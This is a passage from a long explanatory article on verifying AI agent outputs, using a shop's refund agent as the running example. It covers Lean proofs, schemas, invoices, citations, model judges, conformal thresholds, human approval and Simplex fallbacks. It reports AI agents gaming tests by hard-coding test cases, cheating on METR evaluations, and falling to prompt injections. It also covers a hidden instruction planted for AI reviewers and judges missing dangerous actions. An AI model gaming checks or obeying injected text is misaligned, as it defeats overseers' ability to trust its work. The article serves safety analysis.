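Without a formal check, experts have to read the proof, which is slow, and the company's own confidence can't replace their review. In February, OpenAI attempted ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without experts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt the company had been confident in turned out to be wrong. In October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page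 proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question in mathematical physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee first wants to be convinced it is correct.

A valid Lean proof does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, so the check passed even though the written argument was wrong.

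Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid motion. One estimate in the paper bounds a result using four additional derivatives of the input, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, and Lean has not checked the paper's stronger claim. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI's explanation is that its models may have produced two different proofs.

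Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, provided the theorem is stated correctly there, but the Lean version doesn't assure a mathematician who builds on the paper's four-derivative estimate that the estimate is correct.

The formal check was fairly quick in this case. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to the company's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Checks in other fields may take longer, particularly where nobody has written the basic definitions in Lean. Lean also cannot test whether a result is new or interesting. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

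### Weaker checks

Few questions at a refund desk can be settled by proof, so the shop has to use checks that establish less. The table lists these checks roughly from least to most informative.

| Check | What a pass establishes | An error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Output schema | The answer has the required form | An invented order number with the right number of digits |
| Arithmetic or database constraint | The figures agree with each other or with a record | A wrong figure that happens to agree |
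| Citation look-up | The cited source exists | A real source that contradicts the claim |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | A fault on any other input |
| Reasoning over a formal policy | The answer, as translated, is consistent with the rules or follows from them | A mistranslated answer, or a rule that the company wrote wrongly |

The order is approximate because checks differ in the importance of what they test as well as in how certain their results are. A schema guarantees only that an output has the right form, while a good test suite gives confidence, but no guarantee, that a program works.

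A schema describes the form an answer must have, such as an order number of eight digits. Software can enforce it while the model is writing. At each step, the model assigns a probability p(t) to every possible next token t, a word or part of a word. The software removes every token that would break the schema and gives each remaining token the probability

p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

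The finished output therefore always fits the schema, unless the software has a bug or the output reaches its length limit. But this method can force a hallucination. Suppose a customer gives no order number, and the model has a 98% probability of saying so and a 2% probability of writing a digit. If the schema accepts only digits, the software blocks the first option, the 2% becomes 100%, and the model invents an order number. The shop can avoid this by allowing "unknown" as a value.

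### An invoice that adds up

Arithmetic can check some of the content. Suppose an agent copies the courier's invoices into the shop's accounts. A program then recalculates every line and compares the sum with the total in a separate electronic payment request. This table shows one invoice and two faulty copies of it.

| | Courier's invoice | Faulty copy A | Faulty copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 400 × 5.20 = 2,080.00 | 400 × 5.20 = 2,800.00 | 520 × 4.00 = 2,080.00 |
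| Returns | 35 × 7.00 = 245.00 | 35 × 7.00 = 245.00 | 35 × 7.00 = 245.00 |
| Fuel surcharge | 116.25 | 116.25 | 116.25 |
| Sum of the lines | 2,441.25 | 3,161.25 | 2,441.25 |
| Total requested | 2,441.25 | 2,441.25 | 2,441.25 |
| Result | Passes | Fails | Passes |

In copy A, the model swapped two digits and wrote 2,080 as 2,800. The program catches this twice, because 400 × 5.20 is not 2,800 and the lines no longer sum to the total. In copy B, the model mixed up the digits of the quantity and the price, but their product is the same, so all the arithmetic checks pass.

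The shop could tell that copy B is wrong by comparing the quantity with its warehouse records, which show 400 parcels sent. The same comparison would expose a courier who billed for parcels it never carried. Checking the arithmetic alone would not, because a padded invoice can still add up correctly.

The total also needs to come from somewhere other than the model. If the model wrote both the lines and the total, it could leave out the surcharge and give a total of 2,325. The program would miss the error because it would check only that the model's figures were consistent with each other.

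### Sources that exist and sources that support

Checking a citation starts with whether the source exists, which a program can usually establish by looking it up in a catalogue. Even professional publishers often skip this step. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that about 1 in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with 1 in 2,828 in 2023.

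A program that checks citations has to compare the whole reference. In one editorial about academic freedom, at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. Some named real scholars who had never written the article, and others named a real journal but the wrong authors. A program that checked only whether the scholar or the journal existed would have accepted them.

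The second check is whether the source supports the claim. Air Canada's chatbot would have passed only the first check, because the page it linked to was real but contradicted its answer.

A company can narrow this gap by requiring the model to quote the passage it relies on. A program can then confirm that the exact words appear in the source, so the model cannot attribute an invented rule to the page. But the model can still quote the general refund rule and leave out the exception in the next paragraph. Judging whether a passage supports a claim requires understanding both, so the judge is usually a person or a model. Instructions in the source can also manipulate a model judge. Retraction Watch reports that one paper contained an instruction for any AI reviewer to give it a good review, in tiny text that blended into a figure.

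### Answers checked against a formal policy

If a policy's rules are exact, a program can check an answer against them instead of against a quotation. AWS's *Prove It, Part 1*, which promotes Amazon's own product, gives the example of a lending chatbot that tells a customer an 8% mortgage deposit is enough when the lender's policy requires 20%. The product translates the policy into logic, compares each answer with it and identifies the rule that a wrong answer breaks.

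The logical step works as follows. Let P be the policy, F the facts about the customer and A the answer.

- The answer contradicts the policy if P, F and A cannot all be true.
- The answer follows from the policy if P, F and "not A" cannot all be true.

The 8% answer contradicts the policy, but many answers neither contradict the policy nor follow from it. Suppose the policy also requires a steady income, the customer offers a 25% deposit, and the system has no information about the customer's income. "You qualify" is then consistent with the policy and the available information but does not follow from them. A company that blocks only contradictions will let this answer through, while a company that requires proof of every sentence will block many harmless ones, including "Thank you for your patience".

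AWS writes of such proofs, "There is no confidence interval." This is true of the logical step, but a language model normally has to translate the answer from prose into logic first, and that translation can go wrong in the same way as the Navier–Stokes one. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and customer-service prose is not much more exact. When Amazon made the product generally available in 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". That is the vendor's own best-case figure, and it expresses a level of confidence, not a guarantee.

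Such a check would probably have caught the Air Canada error, because "apply before you travel" is an easy rule to formalise and the chatbot's answer plainly contradicted it. A vaguer reply, such as one suggesting that the airline is usually flexible in these cases, would have been harder to check.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to repair its refund calculator and supplies tests based on three old orders. The agent could write a program that only recognises those three orders and returns the expected amounts. This program would pass every test but would not calculate refunds correctly for new orders.

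Cheating of this general kind can greatly change a measurement. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regards neither figure as robust. A company that looked only at whether its automatic checks passed would have counted such attempts as successes without knowing it.

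Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that uses tests to check whether a model's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. This can happen when, for example, a test requires a function name that the problem description never mentions. The other 362 problems probably have fewer such flaws, since they weren't selected for frequent failures. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which would inflate their scores. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

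The shop can make its own tests harder to game by keeping them where the agent cannot read or edit them, and by generating new random orders for each run. A test could check that the refund for each of these orders never exceeds the price paid, and a formal proof could establish this for every possible order. But a calculator that always refunds zero would also meet that requirement, so the shop has to write down what the program must do as well, and it can check only the requirements it has thought to include.

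### Statements that no trusted program can check

For some kinds of output, nobody knows how to write the requirement down. A program can confirm that every figure in a summary appears in the original document, but it cannot check whether the summary left out something important. If a customer writes three paragraphs about a late coat and mentions in passing that the dye caused a rash, a summary may describe the late delivery accurately but omit the rash, which is the most urgent fact.

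A forecast can be checked only after the fact, which may be too late to prevent harm. If a shop's AI system tells a customer on Monday that a refund will arrive by Friday, nobody can verify that on Monday. The shop can use its records to find how often such predictions have come true, which gives some confidence in the next one, but the customer may spend the money before a prediction proves false.

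Advice depends on the customer's aims and on facts that aren't in any database. Whether someone should return a torn coat or accept a free repair depends on how much they like the coat and whether they need it this week. The agent can get the repair time, the refund amount and the deadline right and still recommend the wrong choice.

The shop can avoid part of the problem by limiting what the agent can say. Its staff could write and approve a set of paragraphs about the refund rules, and the harness could restrict the model to choosing among them. Then no customer would receive an invented rule, though the model could still send the paragraph about gift cards to someone who paid by credit card.

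## Fallible checks: model judges, calibrated thresholds and human approvers

Some rules depend on what a text means, such as a ban on misleading replies or on emailing personal data. To enforce them, the shop has to rely on a judge and decide how many missed violations and false alarms to accept.

### Scores and thresholds

Ray, whose theorem on exact rules appeared earlier, also tested model judges. The harness sends each proposed action to a second model and asks it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the action is to break a policy. The gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more forbidden actions, but also more permitted ones.

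Suppose the shop tries one judge at three thresholds on a day with 50 forbidden proposals and 9,950 permitted ones. The error rates are invented.

| Threshold | Miss rate | Forbidden refunds paid | False-block rate | Permitted refunds blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | 1 | 20% | 1,990 |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 3% | about 300 |
| 80 | 40% | 20 | 0.3% | about 30 |

At the middle threshold, the judge stops 45 of the 50 forbidden refunds proposed each day. The 5 it misses add up to more than 1,800 a year. About 87% of the refunds it blocks are permitted, because permitted proposals are so much more common.

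Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model judge replaces the user's approval for riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the judge's two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking. Alone, it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second reasons at more length about actions the first flagged. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

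The miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from cases that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

Other tests have given far worse results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing of auto mode with a miss rate as high as 81%. This appears to be the test that Yan (2026) describes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* as using deliberately ambiguous prompts, so the miss rate depends on the test cases as well as the judge. In the same testing, 36.8% of actions fell outside the judge's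 scope. Adjusting the threshold can't help with these actions because the judge never scores them.

### The limit set by the judge's information

A company can rewrite the judge's prompt, take a vote among several judges or wrap the judge in other software, and all of these can help up to a limit. That limit comes from a result the statisticians Neyman and Pearson published in 1933, which describes the best possible rule for a given body of information.

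1. For each thing x that the judge might see, work out how much more often it occurs with forbidden proposals than with permitted ones: P(x | forbidden) / P(x | permitted).
2. Rank the possibilities from the highest ratio to the lowest.
3. Block from the top of the ranking downwards until the share of forbidden proposals still getting through is down to the miss rate the company will accept.

This order catches the most forbidden proposals for each permitted one it blocks, so any other rule with the same miss rate blocks at least as many permitted proposals. Ray applies the result to gates and concludes that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can do better.

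Nobody knows these ratios exactly, so a real judge usually falls short of the limit, though a stronger model may get closer. To go beyond the limit, the judge needs more information. For example, an honest customer and a lying one may send identical messages about a missing parcel. The judge cannot tell them apart from the messages alone, but it might if it also sees the courier's delivery scan.

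Ray demonstrated this with 123 tool calls from AgentDojo. Each call appeared in two versions, one where the instruction came from the trusted user and one where it came from untrusted text the agent had read. The calls themselves were identical, so a judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. Seeing the source of the instruction as well helped only judges capable of using that information. With it, a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter judge and 50% for one with half a billion parameters.

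More information can even make a real judge worse. Anthropic found that auto mode's judge performed less well when it could also read the agent's explanations and the results of its tools, so the company removed both. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to a judge that makes the best possible use of its information. But the removal also makes hallucinations harder to catch, because the judge can no longer check whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

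### From one refund to many

A judge's misses compound over many steps, just as the agent's own errors do. Let q be the share of proposals that are forbidden, β the judge's miss rate and H the number of steps. The chance that at least one forbidden action goes through is

unsafe rate = 1 − (1 − q × β)^H

A step goes wrong if the proposal is forbidden and the judge misses it, which has probability q × β. For the refund agent, that is 1/200 × 1/10, or 1 in 2,000. A 20-step task has about a 1% chance of including a forbidden action. With 10,000 requests a day, the shop has a 99.3% chance of letting through at least one forbidden refund daily.

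For a customer who makes only forbidden requests, q is 1. If the judge misses 10% of forbidden requests, such a customer has a 52% chance of getting at least one past it within 7 attempts and a 90% chance within 22.

The formula assumes that forbidden proposals arise independently and at a constant rate, that the judge's errors at different steps are independent, and that blocking an action does not affect later proposals. Real systems break all of these assumptions to some degree. For example, a judge's errors are not independent if it always gives the same verdict on the same words, because it will then either catch or miss every repeat of a request.

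A block can also lead the agent to try something else. Ray proves that two agents can look the same in every test without a gate and get the same scores from the judge, yet behave differently after a block. One may stop, while the other proposes a new violation. The shop therefore has to test its agent with the gate on.

### Stated confidence and abstention

The shop could also ask the agent how sure it is and hold back the doubtful answers. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence in each of 1,000 replies and staff find 850 of them correct. The shop can then read "95%" as 85%, as long as the model and the mix of questions stay the same.

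Good calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. If 199 out of 200 refunds are permitted, an agent that reports 99.5% confidence that each one is permitted is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same every time, so it doesn't help identify the forbidden refund. Abstention works only if the agent's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong.

Yan tested a model that labels software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so that a user can forbid a whole category. In simulated bans, the labels missed 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Letting the model abstain, by sending every label with a confidence below 0.6 to a person, reduced the misses to 11% but raised the needless interruptions to 7%.

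The improvement was small because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for only 3 of the 120 tools. Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels across runs. The model was generally less confident in these unstable labels, but its confidence was not always low enough to trigger a review.

Stated confidence is also often too coarse for fine adjustment. If an agent only ever says 80%, 90% or 95%, thresholds of 91% and 94% have the same effect. With one training method, *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found similar ranges where moving the threshold changed nothing. A confidence score from a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, gave finer control.

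### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate even if the judge's scores are not calibrated.

1. Collect n past proposals that staff have confirmed as forbidden, and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose a target miss rate δ and calculate k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score and block everything that scores at least that much.

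With 199 forbidden proposals and a target of 10%, k is 20, so the threshold is the 20th lowest score.

The method assumes that the next forbidden proposal and the collected ones are exchangeable, which means that any order of them is equally likely. The new proposal's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The proposal gets through only if its score lands in one of the lowest k places. However poor the judge is, the chance of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ.

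*CORA* (2026), a design for agents that operate phone apps, uses a more general formula. It chooses the most permissive threshold for which

(number of harmful actions allowed in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The added 1 counts the next, unseen action as harmful in advance.

The result is an average over future cases and over the calibration samples the shop might have drawn. An unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more than the target. The average can also hide large differences, for example if a judge misses 2% of wrong amounts and 30% of wrong recipients. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) deals with this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of field in a tool call.

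A buyer also needs to ask which cases the percentage is based on. CORA's formula covers all proposals, while Ray's covers only the forbidden ones. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) covers the answers a model gives when it does not abstain. A 1% target would have very different results for the shop depending on which formula is used.

| The 1% is a share of | Used in | What the shop could still see each day |
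|---|---|---|
| All proposals | *CORA* | 100 forbidden refunds, twice as many as the agent proposes without any gate |
| Forbidden proposals | Ray | One forbidden refund every two days |
| Answers given | *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* | 90 wrong answers, if the agent gives 9,000 |

All three depend on future cases resembling the calibration set. The January returns or a new version of the model would break that assumption. Hostile text that reaches the judge also raises its miss rate. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, favour probabilistic limits on agents but list drift after deployment and non-independent records as unsolved problems. The result of a conformal method is a claim of confidence, although papers on these methods often call it a guarantee.

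A system can also meet this guarantee and still be useless. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) states the underlying condition that the most cautious setting must always meet the target. For a gate, that setting blocks every action, and the method falls back on it whenever there are too few examples. With 15 forbidden proposals and a target of 5%, for example, k is 0.8, which rounds down to 0, so the gate blocks everything.

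A 5% target needs at least 19 confirmed violations, a 1% target needs 99, and a 0.1% target needs 999. The refund agent produces 999 in about 20 days, but staff have to recognise them, including the ones that existing checks miss. Long tasks need more because Ray's basic method divides the target among the steps. Keeping the risk for a whole 20-step task below 5% requires a target of 0.25% for each step, and so at least 399 confirmed violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division, but it requires whole past and future tasks to be exchangeable.

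### Ray's experiments with judges

Ray tried this method in July 2026 with 23 judges. Each scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. Depending on the judge, the chance that a random attack scored higher than a random ordinary task ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better, though 132 items are too few to detect modest differences.

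At a target miss rate of 5%, the thresholds for all 23 judges blocked everything, more because of the sample size than the quality of the judges. Ray used half the items for calibration, and that half contained only 17 or 18 attacks. The target requires at least 19.

At a target miss rate of 10%, the method could set a real threshold, but Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, then blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks while missing about 1% of the attacks. On a separate set of 60 hand-picked tool calls, a different model with 7 billion parameters met the same target with 3% false blocks. The rate of false blocks at a given miss rate therefore depends heavily on how well the judge can tell violations from legitimate calls. A product sold as a guardrail isn't necessarily better at this. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which screens for harmful content, missed 15% of the violations in the hand-picked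 set and 46% of those from AgentDojo, with false blocks of around 10% on both.

Ray then put judges in the path of a working agent and ran 949 tasks containing attacks under each condition.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, higher threshold | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, lower threshold | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

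The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but a gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would also stop many attacks. The improvement from the milder gate could be due to chance. In the office-work part of the benchmark, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so the stricter gate had no measurable safety benefit, but it reduced completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a repetition with 389 pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. In those 5 cases, the block had led the agent to take different steps, and an attack then succeeded.

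Ray's agent was a small model. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a more recent test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Prompt injections succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.8% of the time when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. Against Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off and none with auto mode on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but if it is right, the choice of model mattered more than the presence of a judge.

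### People as approvers

A company that does not trust a model to judge actions may ask a person to approve each one. People also miss forbidden actions and block permitted ones, and several recent studies have measured how often.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's judge caught 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. At the overall rate of 13.6%, a person approving refunds would let through about 43 of the 50 forbidden ones each day.

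Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Careful engineers protecting their own systems would probably do better, but low stakes do not explain the decline, since the stakes were equally low throughout a session. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands.

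The decline fits what engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most prompts concern safe commands, so that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Stronger evidence is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, a setting had approved the action automatically.

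Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because people also approve too much when there is little to review. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant under one of three arrangements. Each session lasted about 11 minutes and covered 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

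| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own standing rules allow, forbid or ask | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven unrequested actions for human approval, and people approved nearly half of them. When a judge escalates doubtful cases, the safeguard therefore depends on the decisions of the people who review them. Having fewer prompts to answer did not make these people more careful.

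The standing rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since Yan counts any unrequested action as overreach, even a phone call to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some of the third group later instead of at random, which makes that comparison less reliable.

### When reviewers do better

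Medical studies give a more favourable picture. They test for automation bias, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes as adopting a machine's advice without checking it independently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a mistake after right advice in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's advice in only 0.6% of observations, and improvements were more common.

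These percentages include all the cases in which the AI was right, so they can't be compared with the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers missed. Still, it probably helped the pathologists that they could examine the tissue themselves and that, in the first study, they had recorded an opinion before the advice arrived. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in production systems show the approver only the command, on a single line.

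Giving human approvers more information seems to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

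| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

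The fourth display quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact action, states its combined effect in one sentence and links that sentence to the events behind it. For report.csv, it would show the reviewer that the file came from raw invoice rows and is about to go to the auditor. Most of the improvement across the four displays came from adding facts. The improvement from the last step, which replaced a log with an organised summary, could be due to chance, since the estimated difference ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

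Reviewers with the best display still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, even though half the actions they saw were unsafe. A reviewer who sees one forbidden refund in 200 would probably be less alert. The summary can also be wrong, because it comes from software that tracks where each file originated, and that software detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. Explanations do not reliably protect reviewers from bad advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

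Careful review also takes time. Reviewing 10,000 refunds a day at 33 seconds each would take 92 hours, or about twelve people working eight hours without a break, so the shop has to choose which refunds people review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order: fixed rules first block the clearly dangerous actions, other rules approve the low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends telling the reviewer whether the action is reversible. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as permission for future actions, since they may come from habit or fatigue.

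People seem to give more thought to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its own experiment, which measured routine clicking rather than deliberate review of an occasional important change.

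The shop can find out which of the two its reviewers are doing. If it sends them only refunds above 500 dollars, perhaps 40 a day, it can add a few fake requests that break the policy and count how many they approve. The payment system has to reject the fake requests whatever the reviewers decide. If the reviewers catch all of 60 fake requests, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 5%, provided the fake requests resemble real ones.

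## What happens after a block or an error

When a gate or a reviewer stops a refund, the money stays in the shop's account and the customer still has no answer. The block prevents one harm, but the system is safe only if nothing worse happens while the customer waits.

### When stopping is safe

A reactor trip inserts the control rods and ends the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat, so cooling has to continue, but the reactor can stay shut down indefinitely. An aircraft in flight can't be shut down this way, because switching off the flight controls could be worse than the original fault. Airbus airliners from the A320 to the A380 can therefore fall back to simpler control modes. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an aviation reference page, lists the modes as Normal, Alternate and Direct Laws, plus a mechanical backup.

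Urgent medical triage is more like the aircraft. Suppose a program that sorts patients' messages blocks a doubtful reply to someone with chest pain. The patient has received no wrong advice, but the delay could be fatal. After a block, the program therefore has to act by default, for example by connecting the patient to a nurse immediately, even if many of those calls prove unnecessary.

Blocking a single payment is usually safe for the refund agent, but blocking a step halfway through a task may not be. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a coat for a larger size. The agent cancels the original order, and then the gate blocks the replacement because that size has sold out. The customer now has no order, even though the gate applied its rules correctly. The shop could avoid this by checking the whole exchange before allowing the first step.

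Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list several recovery actions in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems. Most of these actions have a counterpart at the refund desk.

| Recovery action | In a vehicle | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Course correction | Temporarily override the control software | Replace a refund of 120 dollars with the permitted 70 |
| Degraded operation | Reduce speed | Answer questions but make no payments |
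| Halt | Stop in a state from which it can resume | Hold the case for a person |
| Abort | Return to the starting point or shut down | Cancel the exchange and restore the original order |

### The Simplex architecture

If stopping is not safe, something else has to take control. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general design for this, called the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

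1. A complex controller, which nobody has been able to verify, proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out what state the system could be in after that command.
3. If a simple, verified controller could still recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

The monitor does not have to decide whether the command is good. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is proven correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange items but not add, delete or change them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. A fault in the fast program can therefore delay the final list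 but cannot make it incorrect.

In a physical system, the monitor has to switch while recovery is still possible. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can now prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish between the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at present, and a smaller safe set S. If the system's state x is in S, the controller can keep it there:

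x(t₀) ∈ S ⟹ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

The monitor has to act at the edge of the safe set. For a car heading for a wall at speed v with braking deceleration a, that edge is v²/(2a) from the wall. At 100 miles per hour (44.7 metres per second) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres. A monitor that takes half a second to react has to start reacting about 22 metres earlier.

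Hobbs and colleagues also describe a rescue from May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a person. A student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Boeing 777 applies the same principle to software. According to Sha, the plane's sophisticated normal controller should keep it within the limits that a simpler secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years.

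### What runtime assurance promises

Engineers call this family of designs runtime assurance. Its main advantage is that they can verify the monitor and the simple controller once, then update the complex controller without repeating that verification. Aviation rules for learned components are still being developed. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to a hierarchy of AI agents, cites guidance from the European and American regulators and an unfinished joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE. According to the paper, these documents place learned components in a lifecycle with independent verification, so a fallback does not exempt those components from scrutiny. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

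The draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when the safety guarantee is independent of the model. A gate that tests each proposal separately may not provide such a guarantee, because the chance that it misses something unsafe grows as the model retries after every rejection, just as it does for a judge when a customer keeps asking.

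Their solution is for the gate to determine the whole set of permitted actions without relying on what the model proposes. For the coat with 70 dollars left to refund, the set would be any refund up to 70 dollars, to the original card. Let αₜ be an upper limit on the chance that the set at step t contains an action from which the system might not recover, and let η be the remaining chance that the design's safety argument fails. Then

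P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

for every possible model, including a hostile one. The model affects only how often the fallback takes over and how many tasks succeed. The result assumes that no action bypasses the gate and that engineers have certified the fallback, which is difficult for an agent that talks to customers.

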